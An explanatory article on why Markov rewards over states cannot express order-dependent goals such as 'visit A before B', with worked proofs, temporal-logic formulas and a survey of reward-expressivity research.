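# Why Rewards over States Cannot Express History-Dependent Goals, and What This Means for Inferring What Agents Want

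## What are states, histories, rewards and temporal goals?

A temporal goal is a goal whose fulfilment depends on the order or timing of events, such as fetching the key before opening the door, giving care only after the patient has consented, or keeping a promise made last week. Reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence that studies how an agent can learn to act from rewards, usually describes a goal by assigning a numerical reward to each step and adding the rewards up. How well such sums can express temporal goals is a question in decision theory as much as in engineering, and it matters to anyone trying to infer from people's behaviour what they want.

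In a simple example, three places lie in a row, with C between A and B. An agent starts at C and can move to A or B, but from either of those it can only return to C. Its goal is to visit A and then B, so a successful trip is C, A, C, B.

### States, histories and policies

Researchers usually model a situation like this as a Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each step. A state describes the world at one moment. The junction example has three states, one for each place, and every move succeeds, so all the probabilities are 0 or 1.

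The process is "Markov" because the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, the chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook that sets out the framework, treats this as a requirement on the state rather than on the world. The state must include everything about the past that affects what happens next. In the junction, the agent's location is clearly enough to predict movement, but it is less clear whether it is enough to state the goal.

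A history is the whole sequence of states and actions up to a given moment, and a completed history is a trajectory. In the junction, the places reveal the actions, so a history can be written as a list of places. When the agent comes back from A, it is in state C, as it was at the start, but its history is now C, A, C instead of just C.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. A stationary policy depends only on the present state. It can involve chance, such as a coin toss at C, but the odds are the same every time the agent is at C. A history-dependent policy can also depend on the past. For example, the policy "At C, go to A if you have not been there yet, and otherwise go to B" depends on the past and achieves the goal.

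### Rewards and the return

A Markov reward is a number that depends only on the state, on the state and action, or on the transition from one state to the next, regardless of what happened earlier. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) gives reasons for focusing on these rewards. Markov rewards are standard in the field, and they match how several sciences use reward, as a measure of the immediate worth of a state of affairs, such as the cost of buying a solar panel. Rewards that depend on the whole history are also hard to learn, because the number of possible histories grows so fast. In the junction, ten outings from C allow 1,024 different orders of visits, with only three states.

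The agent's aim is to make the return as large as possible. The return is the sum of the rewards along a trajectory, with later rewards usually counting for less:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + γ³R₄ + …

Here R₁ is the reward for the first step, R₂ for the second, and so on, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. When γ is 0, only the next reward counts, and as γ approaches 1, distant rewards count almost as much as near ones. Discounting also keeps the sum finite when there is no last step. For example, a reward of 1 at every step gives a return of 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9. When the trajectory depends on chance, the agent maximises the expected return, which is the average return over the possible trajectories, weighted by their probabilities.

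Suppose arriving at A earns 1, arriving at B earns 10, arriving at C earns nothing, and γ is 0.9. The trip C, A, C, B then has a return of 1 + 0 + 0.81 × 10 = 9.1. The trip C, B, C, A has a return of 10 + 0 + 0.81 × 1 = 10.81. The wrong order scores higher because the larger reward comes sooner. Other numbers can reverse that ranking, but if the agent has no fixed deadline, no Markov reward makes "A, then B" strictly better than every alternative.

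In the junction, visiting A before B is part of what the agent is to achieve. The visit is not just a helpful step, since the agent can reach B without going through A. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* warns designers against rewarding helpful steps, because a chess program rewarded for capturing pieces may learn to capture pieces and lose the game. Rewards should convey what the designer wants achieved and leave the method to the agent. This warning does not apply to A, because the designer wants the visit itself.

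### The reward hypothesis

The use of rewards is based on the reward hypothesis, which Sutton put forward in 2004. It holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives over time. Temporal goals test this claim.

Sutton's claim assumes that a single number can represent everything the agent cares about, that the agent should judge risky prospects by their expected value, and that the value of a whole trajectory is the sum of the rewards received along the way. Goals about order are hardest to reconcile with the last assumption, especially when each reward can depend only on the latest step. The usual model requires rewards to be Markov in this sense, but Sutton's wording does not.

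Even people who work with the hypothesis daily disagree about it. In their chapter, Sutton and Barto call rewards flexible and widely applicable, but concede that the framework may not usefully represent every problem of learning to make decisions, and ask readers to look for clear exceptions as an exercise. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) count the hypothesis among the three dogmas in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*.

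### Expected utility

The commitment to expected value has an older and more careful defence. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published a theorem about preferences over lotteries, where a lottery is any assignment of probabilities to outcomes. It rests on four conditions, or axioms:

- *Completeness*: of any two lotteries, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- *Transitivity*: someone who finds L at least as good as M, and M at least as good as N, finds L at least as good as N.
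- *Independence*: someone finds L at least as good as M exactly when they find a mixture of L and N at least as good as the same mixture of M and N. A common extra possibility makes no difference.
- *Continuity*: if L is at least as good as M, and M at least as good as N, then some mixture of L and N is exactly as good as M.

The theorem is that a person's preferences meet these four conditions if and only if there is a utility function, a number for each outcome, such that the person finds one lottery at least as good as another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high. The numbers are unique except for the choice of zero and unit, as with temperature scales. Continuity gives a way to measure them. Suppose C, A, C, B has a utility of 1 and C, B, C, B has a utility of 0. If someone is indifferent between C, A, C, A for certain and a lottery with a 30 per cent chance of the first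 trip and a 70 per cent chance of the second, then C, A, C, A has a utility of 0.3 for that person.

The theorem does not specify what counts as an outcome. If the outcome is the agent's final location, then the trajectories C, A, C, B and C, B, C, B have the same utility because both end at B, so the order of visits cannot affect utility. If the outcome is the whole trajectory, the utility function can rank them differently. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) states the theorem with histories as the outcomes, and needs a further axiom before the utility of a history can be broken into Markov rewards.

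A return is one kind of utility function over trajectories, computed by adding up the rewards at each step. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) makes the same distinction. Utility functions can be defined over arbitrarily long sequences, so they can represent preferences that extend over time, while the reward representation also assumes that a sequence's utility is the sum of rewards for its states and actions. An agent can satisfy all four axioms and still have a goal that no such sum expresses.

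### Inferring rewards from behaviour

Ordinary reinforcement learning finds good behaviour for a given reward function, while inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from observed behaviour. As *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance* (Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz, 2018) describes the task, IRL takes an MDP without its reward function and a set of trajectories from the observed agent, called the demonstrator. It returns a reward function that explains the trajectories, typically one under which the demonstrator's behaviour is close to optimal. Usually more than one reward function fits, since doubling every reward, for instance, doesn't change which behaviour is best.

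Real people make mistakes, so many IRL methods assume only that better choices are more likely. Under the most common assumption, Boltzmann rationality, the probability of a choice is proportional to exp(β × its expected utility). At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows they pick the best option more reliably. This lets an algorithm treat an odd choice as a mistake rather than proof of an unusual desire.

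IRL is an appealing way to model what people want because human values are too complicated for a programmer to write out by hand, and they may change. Inferring values from behaviour might avoid this problem, and economists have long inferred preferences from choices in a similar way, which they call revealed preference. But the standard method fixes the form of the answer before any behaviour is observed. If an observer records someone going from C to A, back to C and on to B, day after day, the method has to explain this by assigning numbers to places and moves.

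### Three meanings of "before"

Linear temporal logic (LTL), a language for describing sequences, avoids that restriction. Amir Pnueli proposed it in 1977 for checking computer programs. It adds a few operators to "and" (∧), "not" (¬) and "if … then" (→). In these formulas, A means "the agent is at A", and likewise for B.

- X A: the agent is at A at the next step.
- F A: the agent is at A now or at some later step ("eventually").
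- G A: the agent is at A now and at every later step ("always").
- (¬B) U A: the agent is at A at some step, and at no step before that is it at B ("until").

The operators describe the order of steps and do not measure time in seconds. An LTL formula is an example of a specification, a yes-or-no condition on whole trajectories. A condition on the final state alone could not distinguish the trajectory C, B from C, A, C, B, since both end at B. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (Quartey, 2026) makes the general point for robots that a goal naming only the final state leaves out every requirement on the way there.

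Writing the junction goal in LTL exposes an ambiguity in the English word "before". *Specification Patterns for Robotic Missions* (Menghi, Tsigkanos and colleagues, 2019) sorts the recurring problems in 245 robot mission requirements from the robotics literature into 22 patterns. Its opening example is a robot that has to visit the kitchen and then the office. An expert might well write F(kitchen ∧ F office), but a robot that visits the office, then the kitchen, then the office again also satisfies this formula. Putting an X in front of the inner F requires a strictly later office visit but still allows earlier ones, as Quartey notes for a similar pair of places. To rule out the earlier visits, Menghi and colleagues add the condition (¬office) U kitchen.

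"A before B" can accordingly mean at least three things:

- *No B until A*, or (¬B) U A. This forbids an early visit to B but does not require B at all.
- *A and later B*, or F(A ∧ F B). This requires a visit to B after a visit to A but does not forbid an early one.
- *Both together*, or F(A ∧ F B) ∧ ((¬B) U A). B has to come, and it must not come until A has.

Four short sequences of visits show how they differ. The letters leave out passages through C, and the agent goes to neither place again after the last visit listed.

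| Visits | No B until A | A and later B | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB | yes | yes | yes |
| BA | no | no | no |
| BAB | no | yes | no |
| AA | yes | no | no |

BAB fails "no B until A" because its first visit is to B, but it satisfies "A and later B" because it visits B again after A. AA never reaches B, so it satisfies "no B until A" but fails "A and later B". Only AB passes all three tests, including "both together", which is the goal of the agent in the junction.

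People express all three meanings in ordinary speech. *Grounding Complex Natural Language Commands for Temporal Tasks in Unseen Environments* (2023) pairs everyday commands with formulas. A command like "Avoid the school till you see the bookstore" expresses only a ban. "Visit the sandwich shop, followed by the café" requires a sequence but allows an early visit to the café. "Find the gift shop, but not until you find the currency exchange first" combines the sequence with the ban. The paper gives a slightly shorter formula for this last type of command, which for two places is F B ∧ ((¬B) U A). The meaning is the same, because if B happens at some point and cannot happen until A has, then B happens once A has.

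As defined above, (¬B) U A requires that A eventually happen, so an agent that never leaves C fails it. That suits the junction but not consent, because a carer whose patient never consents, and who therefore never gives the treatment, has done nothing wrong. For such cases logicians use a "weak" until, which still bans B until A occurs but doesn't require that A ever occur. A promise needs a different formula, G(promise → F keep), which requires that whenever the agent makes a promise, it keeps that promise then or later. An agent that makes no promises satisfies this formula.

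## When and why does a reward over states fail to express "reach A before B"?

A formula in linear temporal logic (LTL) can require A before B, but a sum of Markov rewards usually does not preserve the order of the steps. Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove pointed out in *Rewarding Behaviors* (1996) that people often want to reward behaviour that extends over time. *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2026) still calls the limit to Markov rewards a critical restriction, because many practical tasks consist of a sequence of steps.

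A reward expresses the goal only if the right order earns a strictly higher return than any wrong one. A tie is not enough, because if every reward is zero, every trajectory ties for best.

### Two round trips

Suppose the agent makes two round trips from C and then stops. Let x be the discounted reward for a round trip to A, measured from when the agent leaves C. This is the reward for moving from C to A plus γ times the reward for moving back. Let y be the same for B. Both x and y can be any number, including a negative one. Let δ be the discount over one round trip, which is γ² because a trip takes two moves. With γ = 0.9, δ is 0.81, and the returns are as follows:

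| Visits | Return | If x = 1, y = 0 | If x = 0, y = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB | x + δy | 1 | 0.81 |
| BA | y + δx | 0.81 | 1 |
| AA | x + δx | 1.81 | 0 |
| BB | y + δy | 0 | 1.81 |

For AB to beat BA, x + δy must be greater than y + δx, which rearranges to

(1 − δ)(x − y) > 0.

Since 1 − δ is never negative, x must be greater than y. For AB to beat AA, x + δy must be greater than x + δx, which rearranges to

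δ(y − x) > 0.

So y must be greater than x. No pair of numbers satisfies both conditions, and therefore no Markov reward makes AB better than both BA and AA.

AB and BA contain the same two trips, so their returns can differ only through discounting. Discounting gives a higher return when the larger reward comes first, so for AB to beat BA, A must have the larger reward. But AB and AA differ only in the last trip, so for AB to beat AA, B must have the larger reward. These requirements conflict because a trip to B earns y whether or not the agent has already been to A. Changing γ doesn't help, because AB and BA always tie without discounting, and AB and AA tie when γ is 0. Adding the same further trips to each sequence changes nothing, because their rewards cancel out of the comparisons.

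A designer might want to reward A only once, and B only after A. These rewards would work, but both conditions depend on the history, so the rewards are not Markov.

The proof covers "A and later B" as well as the combined goal, since AB is the only pair of visits that satisfies either. "No B until A" is a little different because it allows both AB and AA. With x greater than y, the agent obeys the ban by never going to B. If the designer wants AB and AA to count as equally good, x has to equal y, but then BA earns just as much, so the reward can't match what the ban permits and forbids.

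### When reaching B ends the task

Many tasks end when the agent reaches its goal. Suppose that arriving at B ends the task and there is no deadline. Let y now be the reward for the single move from C to B, while x and δ keep their meanings. The agent in effect chooses how many times to visit A before it goes to B, if it ever does.

Going straight to B returns y, and visiting A once first returns x + δy. The visit is worthwhile only if

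x > (1 − δ)y.

Visiting A for ever returns x + δx + δ²x + …, which adds up to x/(1 − δ). For x + δy to beat that, δy must be greater than δx/(1 − δ), or

(1 − δ)y > x.

Again, the two conditions contradict each other. The table shows the case where y is 10 and γ is 0.9, so (1 − δ)y is 1.9.

| x | Straight to B | A once, then B | A twice, then B | A for ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 9.1 | 8.37 | 5.26 |
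| 1.9 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 10 | 11.1 | 11.99 | 15.79 |

When x is 1, the agent skips A. When x is 3, it never gets to B, and at exactly 1.9 it is indifferent among these options. Each trip to A earns x but delays the reward for B, which reduces that reward's value by (1 − δ)y. The agent faces the same trade-off every time it stands at C, so if one trip to A is worth the delay, so is the next. The conclusion also holds without discounting, because x must then be positive for A to be worth visiting, and the total reward from endless visits to A grows without limit.

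### The same state, the same choice

A more general argument shows the problem without calculating any returns. Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman (2022), in *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures*, recall a standard result: an MDP always has an optimal policy that is stationary and deterministic, meaning that it picks one fixed action in each state. In a finite MDP with discounting, this is because the agent has the same moves available when it returns to C as it had at the start, and they lead to the same future rewards. Its next move can't change the rewards it has already earned. So if going to A was best the first time, it is best again.

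In the junction, a stationary deterministic policy sends the agent from C to A every time or to B every time. The goal requires the agent to go to A first and B later, so neither policy achieves it. But for any Markov reward, one of these two policies is optimal, so a policy that achieves the goal cannot be strictly better than both.

This argument applies to maps of any size on which the right behaviour requires different actions in the same state, including maps where moves have uncertain results. The calculation for two round trips is still needed, because when the number of moves is fixed, the best action can depend on how many are left, and there may be no optimal stationary policy. The junction is one case of a wider result by Abel and colleagues, who prove that there are tasks that no Markov reward can express.

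Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Value Alignment or Misalignment*, apply the stationary-policy argument to social and moral norms. Their example has three states in a row. One norm requires an agent that has been at the left end to go through the middle to the right end, and another requires an agent that has been at the right end to go back to the left. The correct action in the middle state therefore alternates between moving right and moving left. They argue that any stationary policy, deterministic or random, breaks the norms half the time.

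No such policy can do better than half. An agent that always turns right in the middle obeys the norm on its first pass, then breaks it on every later pass by returning to the end it has just left. If an agent instead turns right with probability p, two successive turns differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most one half and reaches that maximum only when p = 1/2.

### Tossing a coin at C

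A randomised stationary policy can do better in the junction than in that example, because the agent only has to get the order right once. Suppose again that B ends the task, and that at each visit to C the agent goes to A with probability p and otherwise to B. If it goes to A first, it will eventually go to B as long as p is less than 1, so it achieves the goal with probability p.

At p = 0.9, the agent succeeds 90% of the time and makes nine trips to A on average. At p = 0.99, it succeeds 99% of the time but makes 99 trips on average. At p = 1, it never reaches B, so it always fails. A stationary agent that acts randomly can therefore get arbitrarily close to certain success, but only by making many wasted trips to A, and no value of p is best. If the agent can continue after reaching B and the goal is only "A and later B", it succeeds with probability 1 in the long run for any p strictly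 between 0 and 1.

No Markov reward makes such a policy the only optimal one. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, show that a reward determines a set of optimal actions in each state, and that every policy choosing only from those sets is optimal. So if tossing a coin at C is optimal, both moves are optimal, and so are the policies of going to A forever and going straight to B. This is the tie at x = 1.9 in the table. They give the example of playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability, which no Markov reward can make the only optimal policy.

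Laroche and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, every history-dependent policy has a matching stationary policy, which may choose actions at random, with the same discounted visit counts. These are the expected numbers of times the agent takes each action in each state, with an action at time t weighted by γᵗ. The two policies have the same expected return, because the return depends only on the rewards and these counts. *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces* (2018) takes the same equivalence from earlier work, so the result is not new.

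With γ = 0.9 and the task ending at B, the agent that visits A and then B leaves C for A at time 0, which has a discount weight of 1, and leaves C for B at time 2, which has a weight of 0.81. The matching stationary policy goes from C to A with probability 1/1.81 (about 55 per cent) and to B with probability 0.81/1.81 (about 45 per cent). Its expected return is x + 0.81y, the same as that of the agent that always visits A first, but it fails about 45 per cent of the time by going straight to B.

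So under every Markov reward, an agent that never fails and an agent that fails nearly half the time are equally good. Littman, Topcu and colleagues (2017), in *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL*, explain that this happens because a reward function can value behaviour only through discounted expected visit counts, which don't record the order of visits within a trajectory. Laroche and colleagues illustrate the same limitation with an agent that repeats one action exactly n times and then stops. The stationary policy with the same visit counts produces trajectories of random length.

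### When the world keeps a trace of A

All these arguments assume that the agent is in the same state at C before and after it visits A, which is often not the case. Suppose there is a key at A and a locked door at B. Having the key affects what happens at the door, so a proper state has to include whether the agent has it. "At C without the key" and "at C with the key" are therefore different states, and a stationary policy can send the agent to A from the first and to B from the second.

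It is now enough to give a reward of 1 for opening the door, which ends the task. The trip C, A, C, B returns 0.81, while going straight to B returns nothing because the door stays shut. Extra trips to A only delay the reward. The visit to A needs no reward of its own because in this version it is only a helpful step.

If the agent could break the lock, that reward would favour breaking it, since the agent would get its reward of 1 sooner. The designer could then reward opening the door only when the agent has the key. This is still a Markov reward, because whether the agent has the key is part of the state. So the world doesn't need to enforce the right order, as long as the state records what the order was.

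Consent is harder to express, because an injection works just as well without it. If the state describes only the patient's health, the injection leads to the same state whether or not the patient agreed first. A signed form in the patient's notes would solve the problem if the state included the notes.

A trace also has to record the right thing. If someone else hands the agent a key, it can open the door without going to A, so the reward expresses "have the key when you open the door" instead of "visit A first". *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues, 2017) describes a robot that may walk through water but must then dry off before it recharges. The paper points out that this rule requires two bits of history, whether the robot is wet and whether it has ever recharged while wet. Wetness is a physical trace, but once the robot has dried off,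 its body may show no sign that it recharged while wet.

The same issue arises in a mining task in *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025). An agent that follows the prescribed order and reaches the marketplace earns 1 if it has collected gold and 1.1 if it has collected platinum, while breaking the order earns nothing. The agent's location doesn't determine the reward, but a list of what it is carrying would at least distinguish gold from platinum. If the environment's state doesn't record the relevant history, a modeller can add a memory state. *RM-VLM* (2026) explains that this makes a history-dependent reward Markov on the enlarged state.

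### When the right path never returns to a state

The problem doesn't arise on some maps. If a direct passage connects A and B, and the task ends at B, the agent can go from C to A to B. It passes through C only once, so it never has to make two different choices there.

Skalse and Abate construct a reward for any stationary deterministic policy by assigning 0 to the action the policy takes in each state and −1 to every other action. Here, the moves from C to A and from A to B each earn 0, and every other move earns −1. The path C, A, B returns 0, going straight from C to B returns −1, and every other route includes at least one penalty.

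The recipe is so general that Skalse and Abate call the question of whether a reward can express a task "rather trivial" if the task is only to follow a given policy of this kind. They prefer a stricter test, in which the reward must also rank all the other policies correctly. Learning algorithms often fail to find the best policy in complex environments, so the ranking of the imperfect ones matters too.

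### When there is a deadline

A deadline can also help, because the number of moves left can stand in for memory. Suppose that B ends the task, the agent has at most three moves, and there is no discounting. Arriving at A earns 1, arriving at B earns 2, and arriving at C earns nothing. There are only three possible trajectories:

- C, A, C, B earns 1 + 0 + 2 = 3.
- C, B earns 2.
- C, A, C, A earns 1 + 0 + 1 = 2.

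The right order is strictly best. With three moves left at C, the agent should go to A, because it will still have time to reach B. With one move left, it should go to B, because B earns more than A. The deadline prevents the endless trips to A that made the earlier attempt fail. The right order is still best with discounting. With γ = 0.9, the returns are 2.62, 2 and 1.81.

These rewards depend on B ending the task. If the agent could continue after B, C, B, C, A would also earn 3, and C, B, C, B would earn 4. In that case, a reward of 2 for leaving A and 1 for arriving at B still works. C, A, C, B then earns 3, and the other three trajectories earn 2 or less. The deadline falls before the agent can leave A a second time, so only an early visit to A earns the 2. The proof for two round trips doesn't rule this out, because it applies only when the agent completes both trips.

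The number of moves left is an unreliable substitute for memory if moves can fail. If a failed move leaves the agent where it was, the agent may end up at C with one move left and not have visited A. With the original rewards, B still earns more than A, so the agent goes to B anyway. If A stands for the patient's consent and B for the treatment, a delay in asking leads to treatment without consent.

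### A reward for one path

When the path never returns to a state, or a deadline rules out the alternatives, the designer chooses the rewards to fit a particular map or time limit. Those rewards produce the right trajectory there but may produce a quite different one elsewhere. If the direct passage between A and B is closed, the agent can still reach A before B by going back through C. But under the rewards of 0 and −1, with γ = 0.9, that route returns −0.9 − 0.81 = −1.71, while going straight to B returns −1. The agent therefore skips A, although someone who wanted to visit A before B would have taken the longer route.

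The deadline example fails in a similar way. If the designer keeps the rewards of 1 for A and 2 for B but removes the deadline, then with γ = 0.9 the trip C, A, C, B still returns 2.62, while going back to A for ever returns 5.26. The agent therefore never reaches B, even though the same rewards produced the right order when it had only three moves.

In both cases the reward specifies only the relative worth of certain moves, not the requirement that made those moves right. To choose the numbers, the designer already had to know the desired trajectory and the alternatives the map allowed. Adding or removing alternatives can change which trajectory has the highest return, even when the goal stays the same.

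Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues found this kind of failure in a Markov reward fitted to demonstrations by inverse reinforcement learning. They had removed the water from their robot's world, leaving the simpler task of reaching a charging tile without touching lava. With a discount factor of 0.69, a robot maximising the fitted reward avoided the lava and recharged. When they removed one charging tile and changed nothing else, the route that maximised the same reward went through the lava. The example doesn't involve the order of visits, so it shows that fitted rewards can be fragile even for simpler goals.

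A change in probabilities can be enough to make a reward over states fail. Littman and colleagues consider an agent that should reach a goal without entering a bad state on the way, which is an "until" goal like those in the junction. One action always takes the agent through a bad state for one step and then to the goal. The second reaches the goal safely unless the agent slips, in which case the agent stays in a bad state for ever. Only the second action can satisfy the requirement, so the agent should take it unless a slip is certain.

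In this example, γ is 0.8, reaching the goal earns a reward of 1, and each step in a bad state incurs a penalty r. When the chance of a slip is 10 per cent, any penalty above 0.16 makes the agent choose correctly. When it is 30 per cent, no penalty does. Increasing r raises the penalty for the single bad step, but it raises the expected penalty for being stuck for ever by more. The threshold is 20 per cent, where increasing r raises the expected penalty of both actions equally. The requirement is only about whether the agent ever enters a bad state, but the total penalty also depends on how many steps it spends there.

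Abel and colleagues prove that for some tasks, a different Markov reward can express the task in each of a set of environments, but no single Markov reward can express it in all of them. This can happen even when the environments have the same states and actions, so a designer who knows all the environments in advance may still be unable to find one reward that works in every one.

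## Which other goals are out of reach of a Markov reward, and can a given goal be tested?

In the junction, a Markov reward fails because the agent has to make different choices in the same state. Markov rewards also cannot express some goals that an agent can achieve without remembering anything. Abel and colleagues found examples by separating the task a designer has in mind from the question of whether a reward can convey it to an agent. They also devised a test of whether a Markov reward can convey any given task in a finite environment.

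### Three ways to describe a task

The simplest way to describe a task is to name the best policy, but that leaves out how the other policies compare. In a grid with a goal in one cell and a fire in another, an agent that walks into the fire and an agent that never leaves its starting cell both miss the goal, but the first does worse. Abel and colleagues therefore use three richer descriptions:

- *A set of acceptable policies.* A reward realises the task if all the acceptable policies have the same expected return from the starting state and every other policy has a lower one.
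- *An ordering of policies.* The designer ranks some or all of the policies, and their expected returns from the starting state must agree with the ranking.
- *An ordering of trajectories.* The designer ranks trajectories of a fixed length, and their returns must agree with the ranking. This can express a task like "reach the goal safely in under thirty steps, or at least reach the subgoal in under twenty".

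All policies here are stationary and deterministic. For each kind of description, Abel and colleagues prove that there are tasks no Markov reward can realise.

### One tablet a day

The paper's main example has two states and two actions, and a policy is acceptable if it takes a different action in each state. The paper compares this condition to the logical "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two statements is true.

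Suppose a patient should take one tablet a day, either always in the morning or always in the evening. The states are morning and evening, which alternate whatever the patient does, and the actions are to take a tablet or skip it. The state doesn't record whether the patient has already taken a tablet that day.

Let m be the change in return when the patient takes every morning tablet instead of skipping them all, and let e be the same change for the evening tablets. Either number can be negative.

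| Policy | Acceptable? | Return, compared with never taking a tablet |
|---|---|---|
| Morning only | yes | m |
| Evening only | yes | e |
| Both | no | m + e |
| Never | no | 0 |

For "morning only" to beat "never", m must be greater than 0. For "evening only" to beat "both", e must be greater than m + e, so m must be less than 0. No reward satisfies both. The reward for a morning tablet can't depend on what the patient does in the evening, so if the morning tablet is worth taking when the patient skips the evening one, it is also worth taking when the patient takes the evening one.

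A reward can make one of the acceptable policies the only best one, for example by rewarding morning tablets and penalising evening ones. But no reward can leave the patient free to choose between the two. At the junction, no stationary policy is certain to visit A and then B, whereas the patient can follow the rule "always in the morning" without any memory. Memory is needed only to score the behaviour, because whether an evening tablet is right depends on what happened that morning. Bowling and colleagues note that later work by Abel's group resolves the example by constructing a suitable state.

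Abel and colleagues also consider a looser standard, under which acceptable policies can have different returns as long as each one beats every unacceptable policy. The proof above shows that no reward meets this standard either, but for some other tasks a reward can meet the looser standard and not the stricter one. Suppose the patient should take at least one tablet a day, so that only "never" is unacceptable. A reward of 1 per tablet meets the looser standard. No reward meets the stricter one, because m, e and m + e would have to be equal, which makes them all 0, the same return as "never".

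Another of their examples involves two policies that differ only in what they do in a state neither ever reaches. Every reward gives these policies the same return, so no reward can make just one of them acceptable. Bowling and colleagues assume that preferences between policies depend on the histories the policies produce, which are identical here, so they don't treat this as a failure of rewards.

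### Always moving in the same direction

The exclusive-or problem also arises in a grid where the state is the agent's position and the task is always to move in the same direction. The acceptable policies are always left, always right, always up and always down. Suppose "always left" and "always up" are both optimal wherever the agent starts. Then left and up are both optimal moves in every cell, so an agent that goes left in some cells and up in others is also optimal, even though it changes direction.

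The same limit applied to the coin toss at C. Skalse and Abate prove the converse, which makes the condition exact. If each state has a list of permitted actions, some Markov reward makes optimal exactly the policies that take only permitted actions. In a grid of nine cells, the four acceptable policies between them use all four directions in every cell, so every cell's list must permit all four. Those lists permit 4⁹ = 262,144 deterministic policies, and all but four of them break the rule.

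### A test for a given task

For a set of acceptable policies, the test by Abel and colleagues works as follows:

1. Compute the discounted expected visit counts of each acceptable policy. A policy's expected return is the sum of these counts multiplied by the rewards, which are the unknowns.
2. List every unacceptable policy that differs from an acceptable one in exactly one state, and compute its visit counts too. Abel and colleagues call these policies the fringe.
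3. Require all the acceptable policies to have the same return.
4. Require every fringe policy to have a return that is lower by at least some amount ε.
5. Find the rewards that make ε as large as possible. If ε is greater than 0, these rewards realise the task. Otherwise, no Markov reward does.

The rewards need a size limit, because doubling them all would double ε. The result is a linear program, meaning that the constraints and the quantity to maximise are all linear in the unknowns. Computers can solve such problems efficiently.

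The tablet example is small enough to solve by hand. The fringe consists of "both" and "never". Step 3 requires m = e. In step 4, "never" requires ε ≤ m, and "both" requires ε ≤ −e = −m. Since m and −m can't both be positive, the largest possible ε is 0, and the task fails the test.

If only "morning only" is acceptable, m and e no longer need to be equal. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 for each morning tablet and −1 for each evening tablet gives m = 5.26 and e = −4.74. The task passes the test because ε can be 4.74. "Evening only" is not in the fringe because it differs from "morning only" in both states, but its return of −4.74 is still lower than the fringe policies' returns of 0 and 0.53.

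Checking the fringe is always enough, because any policy can become optimal by changing its action in one state at a time, without ever lowering the return. If the optimal policy were unacceptable, a path of such changes from an acceptable policy would pass through the fringe, where returns are lower. The optimal policy must therefore be acceptable. A path to it from any unacceptable policy also passes through the fringe, so no unacceptable policy does better than the best fringe policy.

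This saves a lot of computation. With 20 states and three actions there are about 3.5 billion deterministic policies, but each acceptable policy has at most 40 neighbours in the fringe. For orderings of policies or trajectories, the linear program has one constraint for each comparison the designer makes. The method requires rewards that can take any value. Abel and colleagues prove that if the designer can use only a finite set of values, finding a reward for an ordering of policies is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently.

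### Testing random tasks

Abel and colleagues applied the test to random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, drawing 200 sets for each data point. By default, the environment had four states, three actions, randomly chosen transition probabilities and a γ of 0.95, and each set contained two policies. They then varied one feature at a time.

In nearly every setting, a Markov reward could not express some of the sets of policies. More sets were expressible under the looser standard than under the stricter one. The expressible share fell as the sets grew larger, and fell most noticeably as the policies within a set became less alike. Abel and colleagues caution that these trends may be specific to the environments they chose.

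Skalse and Abate's condition helps explain why similarity matters. If two policies differ in only one state, a reward can make both actions optimal there and only one action optimal in every other state. If they differ in two states, any reward that makes both policies optimal also makes their mixtures optimal. With four states and three actions, 324 of the 3,240 pairs of policies (10 per cent) differ in just one state. In an environment where every policy visits all the states, only those pairs pass the stricter test.

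The experiment is good evidence that inexpressible tasks also occur outside contrived examples. But people don't choose their goals by drawing policies at random, so it doesn't measure what share of real goals a Markov reward can express.

In another experiment, Abel and colleagues used the linear program to design a reward for a grid with a goal, a fire and a 35 per cent chance of slipping sideways. The two acceptable policies were very cautious. Next to the fire, they chose moves that could not lead into it and relied on slips to make progress. A standard learning algorithm quickly found one of these policies with the designed reward. With the usual reward of 1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, the algorithm learned slightly different behaviour. The designed reward had an advantage, though, because Abel and colleagues had worked out the desired behaviour before computing the reward.

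### One reward for several environments

To look for a reward that works in several environments, the designer can combine the constraints from each one into a single linear program.

Abel and colleagues prove that a single reward may not work across environments, even when each environment has a suitable reward of its own. In their example, the agent moves at random from the start to one of two states, left or right. The task is to choose action 1 in the left state and action 2 in the right state. In the first environment, action 1 keeps the agent where it is and action 2 moves it to the other state, so an agent that does the task ends up staying on the left. In the second environment the effects are swapped, so the same choices lead the agent to stay on the right. The reward must therefore be higher on the left in the first environment and on the right in the second.

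This proof covers only rewards that depend on the state alone. A reward that penalises the wrong action in each state is also Markov, and it works in both environments. Abel and colleagues suspect that there are similar examples for rewards that depend on actions, but don't prove it.

### Several objectives

Designers often care about several things at once, such as safety, speed and cost. Skalse and Abate suppose that each objective has its own Markov reward, and that some rule ranks all policies by their expected returns on these rewards. They prove that a single Markov reward can reproduce this ranking only if a fixed weighted sum of the separate rewards gives the same ranking.

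This excludes many natural rules. Suppose a nurse has ten hours to divide between two patients and wants to maximise the care received by whichever patient gets less. The best policy gives each patient five hours. If an hour of care has weight v for one patient and w for the other, giving all the time to one patient scores 10v or 10w. The even split scores 5v + 5w, which is the average of those two scores and so can't be higher than both.

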